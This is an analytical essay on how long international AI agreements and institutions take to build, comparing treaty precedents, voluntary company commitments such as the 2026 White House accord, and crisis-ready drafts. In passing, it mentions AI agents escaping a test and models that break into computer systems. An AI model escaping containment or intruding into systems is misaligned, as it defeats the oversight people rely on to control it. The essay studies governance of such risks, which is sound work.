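*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), by Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, contains the most detailed forecast of how long an international AI agreement would take to establish. Guest considered an agreement that would include the United States and China, forbid training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous goals, and verify compliance through inspections and on-chip mechanisms.

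Guest measures time from a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. If policy elites and the public in both the United States and China had reached this point, and advocates pushed hard for the agreement, he estimates the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that they would then start serious talks with China.

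If serious talks did follow, he expected a signed agreement about four years after the risk awareness moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He began with the average time that five groups of past agreements had taken:

- nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia: 3.4 years, with a weight of 10%;
- the first agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty: 3.9 years, weighted 20%;
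- safeguards agreements between the IAEA and richer countries: 9.4 years, weighted 20%;
- multilateral agreements since 1945: 2.9 years, weighted 20%;
- those multilateral agreements that concerned security and that a great power had proposed: 3.2 years, weighted 30%.

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it slightly, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. He also thought AI tools might help negotiators find compromises. But he noted that AI is somewhat harder to verify than many weapons, and that states have made fewer agreements since the Cold War. Even highly motivated governments, he added, might go slowly while they learned which safety measures worked best.

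Guest admits that the data behind this are thin. Some agreements belong to more than one group, so the groups aren't independent. The groups also measure different periods. The two on nuclear weapons run from the start of formal talks to signature, and the two multilateral ones run from the first written proposal to signature. The 40% figure isn't based on historical data, because Guest could find no good record of how often proposed agreements succeed.

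The safeguards group deserves more attention than its 20% weight suggests. It is the only group that includes time after signing, measured from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its safeguards agreement took effect. Without it, the weighted average would fall to 3.3 years. Yet Guest thought it 70% likely that states would have the AI agreement in force, or would mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. He had not looked at how long verification usually takes to set up. Many countries in the safeguards group had no particular reason to hurry, so 9.4 years is a poor forecast for a frightened government, but it is still a reason not to assume six months.

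A follow-up forecast on the same forum extended the estimate to include the time needed to get a regime working. It kept Guest's four years and added six to twelve months for oversight to start functioning, or as little as one to three months with good preparation. Adding Guest's six months for entry into force gives roughly five years from risk awareness to working checks. The follow-up gave at least a 40% chance of finishing before the agreement stopped being useful. This assumed that AI would transform the economy around 2045, the midpoint of a range of forecasts, so the figure would be lower for anyone who expects this sooner.

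Building an international institution in five years would be fast by historical standards. The time from the start of talks to working compliance checks was about five years for the Montreal Protocol, nine for the IAEA, 13 for the Paris Agreement and at least 17 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol's checks involved no inspectors and relied on states to report their own production and trade.

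These estimates also don't include a start date. If the United States and China had both reached a risk awareness moment by the end of 2026, Guest's interval would put a signed agreement between 2028 and 2034. Neither government backed the September declaration, which suggests that the moment had not arrived, at least with regard to international institutions.

### Bodies that needed no treaty

Guest thought it at least 40% likely that an AI agreement, if states reached one, would begin as something less formal than a treaty. Two financial bodies give an idea of how much time a less formal start can save.

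Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board without having to wait for parliaments to ratify anything. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989 to combat money laundering, and it published its forty recommendations nine months later, in April 1990. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, at their London summit in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

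*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that one reason for such speed is that members of small clubs often agree on a good deal before they start. The Financial Stability Board was also quick to set up because the leaders in London were enlarging and strengthening the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999 and already had staff and a routine.

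The founders gave up several things in exchange. The Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members can ignore its standards without breaking international law. Most countries had no part in writing the rules that both bodies now expect them to follow. Neither body has independent inspectors with a right of entry, and both depend heavily on members reviewing one another. The Board also relies on the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, for its premises and most of its money.

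An institution with weak legal powers can still have influence. The Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their controls, and a listing makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. Monaco was working to get off the list in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). The Task Force wrote standards quickly but took longer to learn to enforce them. It published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after its founding.

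A club of countries could probably agree on AI testing standards or incident reports within a year. It is less clear whether it could put pressure on outsiders. The Task Force has leverage because almost every country needs access to the major financial centres. A club that controlled the supply of advanced chips or cloud computing might have comparable leverage, but it would need the United States as a member. The countries behind the September declaration don't have that leverage by themselves.

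### How well past lead times predict those for AI

Every completed case in the table is an agreement that governments finished, because failed attempts have no lead time to measure. The American plan of 1946 appears only because a different agency succeeded it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1996 by 158 votes to three, has still not entered into force. Adding unfinished cases like this one would raise the average wait, and some of those waits would never end. *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions, most of which will probably never be founded.

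Famous cases can also lead writers to overestimate how long agreements take. Writers on AI tend to cite nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, which required states to give up military power and took the longest to negotiate. The broader group of multilateral agreements in Guest's data averaged 2.9 years from proposal to signature. An agreement to share incident reports would be more like that broader group, while an agreement to limit the training of advanced models would be closer to arms control.

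A crisis also changes the timing, but more for some agreements than for others. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. That September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping one another in an emergency. The notification convention entered into force the following month because it needed the consent of only three states. States did not adopt a convention on binding safety standards for nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after the accident.

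The difference lies mainly in what the agreements required. Governments could promise to report an accident without changing how they ran their reactors. Safety standards affected domestic regulation, which Fischer notes the US government had wanted to keep under national control after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Iraq's secret programme likewise led quickly to special inspections in Iraq, which had just lost a war, while the Additional Protocol for other countries took six years. A serious AI incident might therefore lead to a reporting agreement within months, while limits on training could still take years.

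The comparison with AI is weakest at the final stage. Nuclear inspectors had physical material to measure, and chemical inspectors had known substances and declared factories. Much of the technology for verifying AI has yet to be developed, and a crisis would not remove the need to develop it. Some work could go faster than in the past because a few companies make the most advanced chips and run the largest data centres. But political trends suggest slower progress. *International AI Institutions* notes that states now often prefer to adapt existing organisations, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements.

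For an advisory body writing in 2027, these cases suggest allowing about a year for a club that sets standards, and five to fifteen years from the start of talks for a treaty with working inspections. The treaty estimate is based on a handful of cases and assumes that the talks succeed. It excludes any years spent persuading the United States and China to begin.

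## The case for acting first on what can be done now

A standards club takes less time to set up than a treaty with inspections, but that alone isn't enough reason for an advisory body to recommend it, because a quick institution may turn out to be of little use. People who would start with the club have four reasons. Some think governments won't agree to more. Others think nobody yet knows enough to design more, that present harms deserve scarce attention more, or that people can learn skills in small bodies that the larger ones will need. An advisory body could accept one of these reasons and reject the rest.

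### Governments won't agree to more

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, make a detailed case based on feasibility. They argue that no higher authority can enforce an agreement between states, and that each government regards AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American controls on chip exports undermined the prospects for cooperation. International institutions also involve more states and face more complicated issues than when the post-war bodies began, and their mandates overlap so much that companies can choose whichever forum suits them. CEPS's *Global AI governance is currently like the Tokyo Shibuya crossing* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, adds that organisations already working on AI, such as UNESCO and the OECD, would resist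 a powerful new agency.

Roberts and colleagues accept that an "IAEA for AI" created through the United Nations would have a strong mandate from member states, but they expect that mandate to be brittle when the technology changes. Like the UN advisory body, they think the nuclear comparison has limits. The agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and those companies would have commercial reasons to try to capture it.

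Advocates of acting first would rather strengthen the existing regime complex, the overlapping institutions that deal with AI without a central authority, than consolidate it now. These institutions could align their targets, share more information and agree on who does what. The OECD could supply expert analysis of AI's economic and social effects, ideally at the G20's request, since some states may ignore work from a mostly European organisation. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also treats attempts to consolidate international AI governance as premature.

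Advocates of acting first cite climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments put less effort into one central agreement and more into encouraging cities, companies and individual states to act. The precedent supports their case only in part, because governments still concluded the Paris Agreement, with common reporting rules, six years later.

Expert opinion supports the argument only in part. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer separately and explain their reasoning. Of the 203 specialists in European AI policy who were invited, 29 took part between April and June 2024. Most were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff, and three came from industry. One statement they rated was that treaties or international bodies would provide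 robust global AI governance by the end of the decade.

Of the 21 experts who rated the desirability of global governance, 18 called it desirable or very desirable, and the mean rating was 4.38 out of 5. Of the 22 who rated its probability, eight called it unlikely or very unlikely, eight were neutral, and six called it likely or very likely. The ratings show a gap between what the experts want and what they expect, as Ojanen and colleagues note. But the mean probability rating was 2.91, just below the midpoint, so the experts as a group were far from judging global governance out of reach.

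The panel's other answers are mixed. Of five forums for global cooperation, the experts rated wide cooperation through the UN least important (2.79) and technical standards most important (3.63). Yet ten of 22 listed the absence of global bodies among the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, agreeing that national and regional efforts would ultimately fall short without them. The sample is also small and European, while the governments most able to block an agreement are in Washington and Beijing. Finally, the probability ratings partly reflect what respondents expect advisers and governments to attempt, so an advisory body can't base its ambitions on them alone.

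Roberts and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence against relying on existing bodies. They report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the organisation on its policy tools by early 2023. The Global Partnership on AI, which has fewer members, had made little progress on meaningful initiatives. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body, after concluding that it had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Coordination among these bodies would remove some duplication but would not give them new powers.

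What governments will accept also changes. The UN advisory body's 2024 judgment of this was partly out of date two years later. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers proactive cooperation unlikely, but expects that a crisis could produce a durable system once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. An advisory body that recommends only what governments will accept when it reports will have no proposals ready for such a crisis.

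The IAEA's history, which Roberts and colleagues cite as a reason for caution, also supports founding a modest agency early and strengthening it later. The IAEA gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a reason not to expect a strong agency at once. But because it already existed, it could take on the treaty's inspections.

### Nobody knows enough to design more

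An agreement may also fail because its subject changes during negotiations. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that timing nearly always defeats agreements made before advanced AI arrives, which it calls "a priori" governance. Many governments have not yet understood how much AI may matter to them. When a government does, its priorities change and it reconsiders compromises its negotiators have already made. Talks that begin with deepfakes, copyright or jobs may end with misuse and strategic advantage, which the officials chosen for the original subject may be poorly suited to negotiate.

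Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer markets. When AI became politically prominent, the Act turned into a matter of economic policy with some bearing on security, and decisions moved from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government. These leaders had little reason to trust deals that others had made for other purposes. The Act almost failed, even though the EU has legislative machinery that an international negotiation would lack.

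One participant in the Delphi study recalled that the Act's original risk categories, which sorted AI by how people use it, could not handle general-purpose models well. Lawmakers fixed this before adoption by adding separate provisions, but the participant noted that such laws had been slow to update in the past. If the technology had changed two years later, companies and regulators might have had to work with unsuitable categories for some time.

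By the end of 2023, the worry that governments were moving too early had reached a wide audience. Marietje Schaake's *Foreign Affairs* article that year, *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*, opens with the rush of initiatives in the preceding weeks, including a G7 code of conduct, the Bletchley summit, a planned US-China dialogue on military AI, and agreement on the AI Act, which Schaake expected to set a global standard. Six months later, the Delphi panel was roughly neutral (3.16 out of 5) on whether EU rules would spread in that way.

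Early rules also have political drawbacks. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that companies face the paperwork immediately, but the rules bring benefits only if the predicted danger occurs. Opponents therefore organise quickly, and few people have a reason to defend the rules. Advocates can also lose credibility. Leicht writes that early warnings about AI and pathogens left some decision-makers more alarmed than was justified, and that these decision-makers trusted the same advocates less when evidence suggested that the systems of the time posed limited risk.

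He proposes preparing for narrow agreements that could be reached after something has gone wrong. Experts would write short, modular proposals in the language of security or labour policy and keep them "in the drawer", so that leaders at a crisis summit could adopt one piece without accepting the whole package. He cites as examples the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. He also acknowledges that politicians in a hurry sidelined their experts at Versailles in 1919, and that the Iran deal did not last.

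Governments can, however, draft a text and keep it ready for a crisis more easily than they can prepare an inspectorate, whose tools and staff they would have to pay for years in advance, while the subject is still unpopular. Leicht's approach therefore suits emergency notification or a ban on a specific use much better than limits on training, which would need inspectors. He concedes that his argument is weaker if dangers arrive in sudden jumps, without smaller incidents to alert people first. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was one such smaller incident, so events so far fit his assumption, but there may not be another warning before something worse happens.

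Uncertainty about AI's future is also a stronger argument against detailed rules than against institutions. A body with staff, money and authority to amend its rules can be useful even if nobody in 2027 knows what AI will look like in 2040. The Delphi panel offers modest support. Its experts rated the importance of several factors in keeping the AI Act useful as technology changed. On average, they gave enforcement resources 4.44 out of 5, the ability to amend the law 3.94, and a technology-neutral definition of AI, the usual legal device for making a law last, 3.61. A law's original wording may matter less than having competent people available to revise it.

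### Present harms come first

CEPS gives a different reason for starting with the near term. By October 2023, researchers and technology companies had proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an organisation to certify countries' AI regulation, and several new global agencies. CEPS argued that this debate, and the talk of human extinction that drove it, had weakened regulation that governments were already preparing. It said they had also drawn investment towards artificial general intelligence and probably away from uses such as fighting climate change and curing cancer.

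The main evidence was the delay to the AI Act, which officials had expected in early 2023. The European Parliament postponed its vote so that it could add provisions on generative AI, and the later negotiations ran into difficulty. Meanwhile, the European Commission was considering softer measures modelled on voluntary promises that companies had made to the Biden administration.

This evidence doesn't support much of the charge. The Parliament delayed its vote to cover systems that people were already using, such as ChatGPT, and nothing in the sequence shows that plans for a global agency caused the delay. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with provisions on general-purpose models, so it arrived later but covered more. The Act faced a clearer threat in 2025, when the Commission proposed to loosen its digital rules, which Ojanen and colleagues attribute to geopolitical competition. CEPS shows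 only that money for general AI was rising while total private AI investment fell in 2022, a pattern that could have many explanations.

The broader claim is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that already exist. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

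Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, about its immediate risks, or about its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the control group.

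| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, both effects on existential harm remained clear, as did the 0.18 rise in the first experiment. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing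 immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. But they measure reactions to one short exposure, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills. The study didn't examine distraction in official agendas, staffing and spending, which would matter most to an advisory body. Roberts and colleagues claim that technology companies used speculative harms to frame the Bletchley summit, but they cite a *Nature* editorial, which is weak evidence of influence.

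The case for addressing present harms first works better as political advice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. An institution that deals with such harms may find supporters sooner, and its staff could later take on more distant risks if its mandate were wide enough. A register limited to chatbot harms to users, for instance, would not cover AI agents escaping a test.

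### Small bodies teach skills and build trust

In his 2024 article, Leicht described the national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on them, as the main success of the previous two years. The institutes had built expertise and mostly stayed out of party politics, and industry had little reason to fight them because they placed few burdens on it. He expected their recommendations to carry more weight than those of campaigners when the next chance for legislation came.

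Trust between countries can also start small. New America's *To achieve global AI cooperation we need multidisciplinary dialogues* is loosely inspired by the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists from ten nations seeking ways to limit nuclear risks. The conferences now comprise dozens of meetings with hundreds of experts. However, Pugwash is a famous example that lasted, and such accounts leave out many small dialogues that achieved little.

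Some skills have to be developed in order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint for US federal legislation that OpenAI published. It finds that the duties listed in the blueprint form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, which affects the blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. A government that required audits before anyone had agreed how to conduct them would get paperwork without meaningful scrutiny.

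The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a current test of how much a short deadline can teach. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The one-page text describes four layers of control inside each company:

- technical controls on models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems;
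- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord at first gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials and the companies set them at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, said the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

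The schedule is impressively fast compared with a treaty's. The first deadlines fall 93 days after signature, while the Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification after two years. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether six rival companies met the same dates. If auditors start work, the companies and their government will also begin to learn things that treaty drafters cannot know in advance, such as how much access an auditor needs, how many qualified people exist, and which controls an outsider can test.

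However, meeting the deadlines would not show that the controls work. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December but give that auditor little access, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean report may be weaker evidence than another's. Meeting the deadlines also would not show what the companies would have done anyway, or how they will behave when a safeguard delays a profitable product.

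The accord is also national, so it can supply mainly the skills that this argument promises, and little of the trust. Auditors in the United States may develop skills that international inspectors could one day use, but a report to an American company's board does not give anyone in Beijing confidence in American compliance.

A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment applies a stricter standard in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, which is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and develop standards. The December dates make some of the promises easier to check,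 but all of them remain voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision.

### When a modest body becomes a substitute

All four arguments face the objection that a modest body may take the place of a stronger one. A government that has set up a small office or obtained a set of promises can claim to have dealt with the problem. Companies then have an arrangement they find acceptable and a reason to oppose anything stronger.

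The earlier White House commitments offer the closest evidence on this for AI. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, on subjects such as safety testing and security, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

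The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this measure, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord.

These scores probably understate what companies did, since any measure they kept private counted as zero, and firms have good reasons not to publish security details. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. But they say the design was plainly flawed because nobody created a way to monitor the promises. Without monitoring, they warn, a public commitment can make a company that has changed nothing seem to be taking serious action.

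Later events fit the worry about substitution. The US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, while the voluntary promises stayed in place. Three years after the first of those promises, the White House turned to voluntary promises again, and the former negotiator judged the new text less detailed than the old. The new accord came amid growing calls for regulation, and Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* describes it as an alternative to immediate regulation.

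None of this proves that the modest measure prevented a stronger one. Congress might have passed nothing either way, in which case weak promises were better than none. The accord also didn't end public demand for more. Two weeks after the signing, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. A proper test would compare problems where governments settled for a modest body with similar problems where they held out for a strong one, but such pairs are hard to find.

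Modest bodies in other fields, such as the IAEA and the Financial Stability Forum, have grown. In both cases, governments had come to want more for reasons outside the institution, and already having a small body saved them time. The weak bodies that Roberts and colleagues describe have had no comparable outside pressure to grow, and nothing in their design would create it. The 2023 promises at least specified the event that was supposed to end them. In the 2026 accord, the companies and the president agree only that "over time" it may make sense to write some of its measures into law.

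## The case for designing long-lived institutions early

The IAEA had decades to grow from a modest body into a strong one. Advocates of designing long-lived AI institutions early doubt that these institutions will have as much time. Few of them ask governments to open a full inspectorate next year, and most of their arguments support designing institutions early more strongly than founding them early.

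### When building takes longer than the warning lasts

If governments fund an institution only once they have clear evidence of a danger, it will open too late whenever it takes longer to set up than the time between that evidence and the harm. Getting inspections working within five years of the first clear evidence would be quick by past standards. If the harm came two years after that evidence, the inspections would start three years too late. To have them working in time, governments would have to begin at least three years before anyone could prove they were needed.

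It is hard to predict how long a warning governments will get. With cars and guns, people met weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI might not follow this pattern, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If AI began to speed up its own development and five years of progress happened in one, the smaller failures that usually lead to regulation might never happen. This is a conjecture, and the Hugging Face break-in was one such failure, but governments can't choose whether progress will be gradual or sudden.

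MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that waiting for certainty is like trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. They add that much of the preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. This applies to drafting a charter, testing inspection tools or training a few dozen specialists. A standing inspectorate would cost much more, and a halt to AI development would be expensive from its first day.

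The lead-time argument for starting early is strongest for steps that don't need agreement between governments. An advisory body can shorten the wait by completing those steps first.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's test

One objection to designing long-lived institutions early is that AI, if it becomes far more capable than people, could perhaps design better ones than anyone can today, and faster. On this view, the only problem worth working on now is alignment, which means making sure that such a superintelligence does what people intend, because other plans won't matter if alignment fails and the AI can help with the remaining problems if it succeeds.

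MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote partly to answer this reply. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, but human decisions would not speed up to match. In their example, if the last century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

They accept that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. A problem shouldn't wait in any of these cases:

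- *The challenge arises early.* It arrives before there is AI good enough to deal with it. A group might seize control of a country using AI of middling ability, for instance, and nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group would own it.
- *The window closes early.* The challenge comes late, but the chance to deal with it comes sooner. States are likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Rivals may also agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.
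- *There are time lags.* Treaties take years to negotiate, people take years to train, and officials serve fixed terms. Superintelligence would not necessarily make any of these much faster.

Early work can also change when decision-makers get help from advanced AI, who else gets that help, and what kind of advice the AI gives. For example, civil servants who can't use today's best models because of procurement rules would be slow to benefit from better ones.

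The test can be applied to an inspectorate that enforces limits on training the most powerful models. The challenge arises early almost by definition, because governments would be waiting for help from the same AI that the limits are meant to hold back.

The opportunity to set up inspections may also end early. Inspectors could find a large training run today because it needs an enormous data centre. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years. Governments would want to secure a legal right to enter data centres while these are still few and easy to see.

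The time-lag test is more helpful when applied to each part of the agency than to the agency as a whole. Ratifying a treaty, recruiting inspectors and getting rival states to trust the inspectors all happen at human speed. Designing tamper-proof sensors or searching a draft treaty for loopholes might go much faster with AI's help. So an advisory body could reasonably start now on rights of entry, staffing and the procedure for changing the rules, and leave many technical rules until later.

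The claim about time lags is the weakest part. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no evidence on how much AI could speed up diplomacy, and Guest's forecast for an AI agreement allowed for AI tools that help negotiators compromise. The test also assumes rapid progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI drives very fast technical change, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. If they are wrong, there will be no superintelligence to leave problems to, and the ordinary comparison of lead time with warning still applies.

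### Early choices that are hard to undo

Even an institution that opens in time can have the wrong members or the wrong mandate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes two terms that social scientists use to explain why such mistakes last. *Path dependence* means that past decisions narrow the choices available now, and *lock-in* refers to the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse. Sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others who have already adapted can all make a choice last, even one that began as a small accident.

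Voting rules, for example, can be hard to change once an institution exists. Five states have held vetoes in the UN Security Council since 1945, and amending the UN Charter requires all five to ratify the change. Each of them can therefore block an amendment that would remove its veto.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, applies this reasoning to AI. Founders have to settle an institution's purpose (for example, coordinating other bodies' work or investigating), its geography (who belongs and where its authority reaches) and its capacity (staff and infrastructure). In a coordinating body, the initial members are likely to determine what it works on, which gives them a "first mover advantage". Its voting procedures affect how quickly it can respond to something new. Admitting more members makes it more representative, but the members then need more time to reach an understanding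 before they can act.

Stix adds that governments facing a sudden change often use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. A poor design may therefore have its greatest influence during an emergency. This argument rests on theory and past research rather than a study of AI institutions, few of which existed in 2021.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is a current example. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) classifies AI bodies by membership and purpose. The established Western-led bodies admit states that share certain values and concentrate on managing the risks of advanced AI, and the paper presents China's organisation as the opposite in both respects. The comparison is based on the organisation's stated design, so its eventual members and behaviour may differ.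 But if both models become established, states that later want a single inspectorate will have to reconcile two memberships and two purposes.

Path dependence is also a reason to be careful about starting early. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set systems on a course that later regulation struggles to correct, and recommends designing policies from the outset so that they can be revised or reversed. But waiting also has lasting effects. Stix counts a decision not to create an institution among the choices that shape what comes later, and the Chinese proposal suggests that other founders won't wait. On balance, path dependence is a reason to design the rules for membership, voting and amendment carefully and early, but it gives little reason to fix technical standards in 2027 that will still apply in 2045.

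### Designs kept ready for a crisis

In a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding limits on the most advanced AI are close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights. A crisis could briefly make governments prefer cooperation to inaction. The paper recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements for that moment, and preparing existing bodies to enforce them. The agreements would have a fixed core and modules that governments could match to the kind of crisis.

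Their evidence comes from earlier crises, which had very different results:

| Crisis | What already existed | What governments did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA | Adopted two conventions within months, and one on binding safety standards after eight years |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | Created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
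| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | National bodies such as Britain's new cybersecurity centre | Strengthened national authorities, but built little internationally |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization, with no enforcement powers | Adopted a pandemic agreement whose critical provisions are missing or non-binding |

The financial crisis is the paper's best case. All the major economies suffered at once, people understood how the panic spread, and institutions already existed that could take on new powers. Even so, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, agreed the first version of its new rules, Basel III, in 2010 and didn't finish the package until 2017. Chernobyl, which the paper mentions but doesn't study in detail, gives weaker support, because only the less demanding agreements came quickly.

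COVID-19 shows that great harm isn't enough to make governments cooperate. Officially, more than seven million people died, but governments argued over the virus's origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines. The WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led to little international governance because no institution had the authority to respond or a procedure prepared.

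These cases can't show that durable institutions *usually* follow failure. Wilkinson and colleagues picked their three detailed cases for variety, and starting from crises leaves out the agreements that governments reached without one. For example, governments adopted the ozone convention in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. The paper's own example of a ready-made text, the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on hydrofluorocarbons (gases that contribute to global warming), is good evidence for having a draft ready but little evidence that a disaster is needed. A complete American-led draft had existed for years, and governments used it once their politics aligned.

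To fix the core of an off-the-shelf treaty, states would have to agree in advance on the main obligations and, in general terms, on enforcement, which is much of what the paper itself considers out of reach. Experts can write a text without governments, but negotiators will still have to settle the most difficult points during a crisis.

The months since the Hugging Face break-in are a small test of the theory. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a shared framework for AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the deadline as one year. But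 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the summit produced a political appeal with no firm funding and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider equal harm to the major powers one of the conditions for lasting change, and the break-in did not meet it. The incident drew attention but did not produce an agreement, much as they would predict, though this single case does not support a broader conclusion.

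#### Who writes the rules in an emergency

Emergencies concentrate authority in a few hands, which lets governments act quickly but also excludes people. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that many poorer countries hurt by the financial crisis had little influence on the rules that followed, and that this exclusion helped entrench inequalities.

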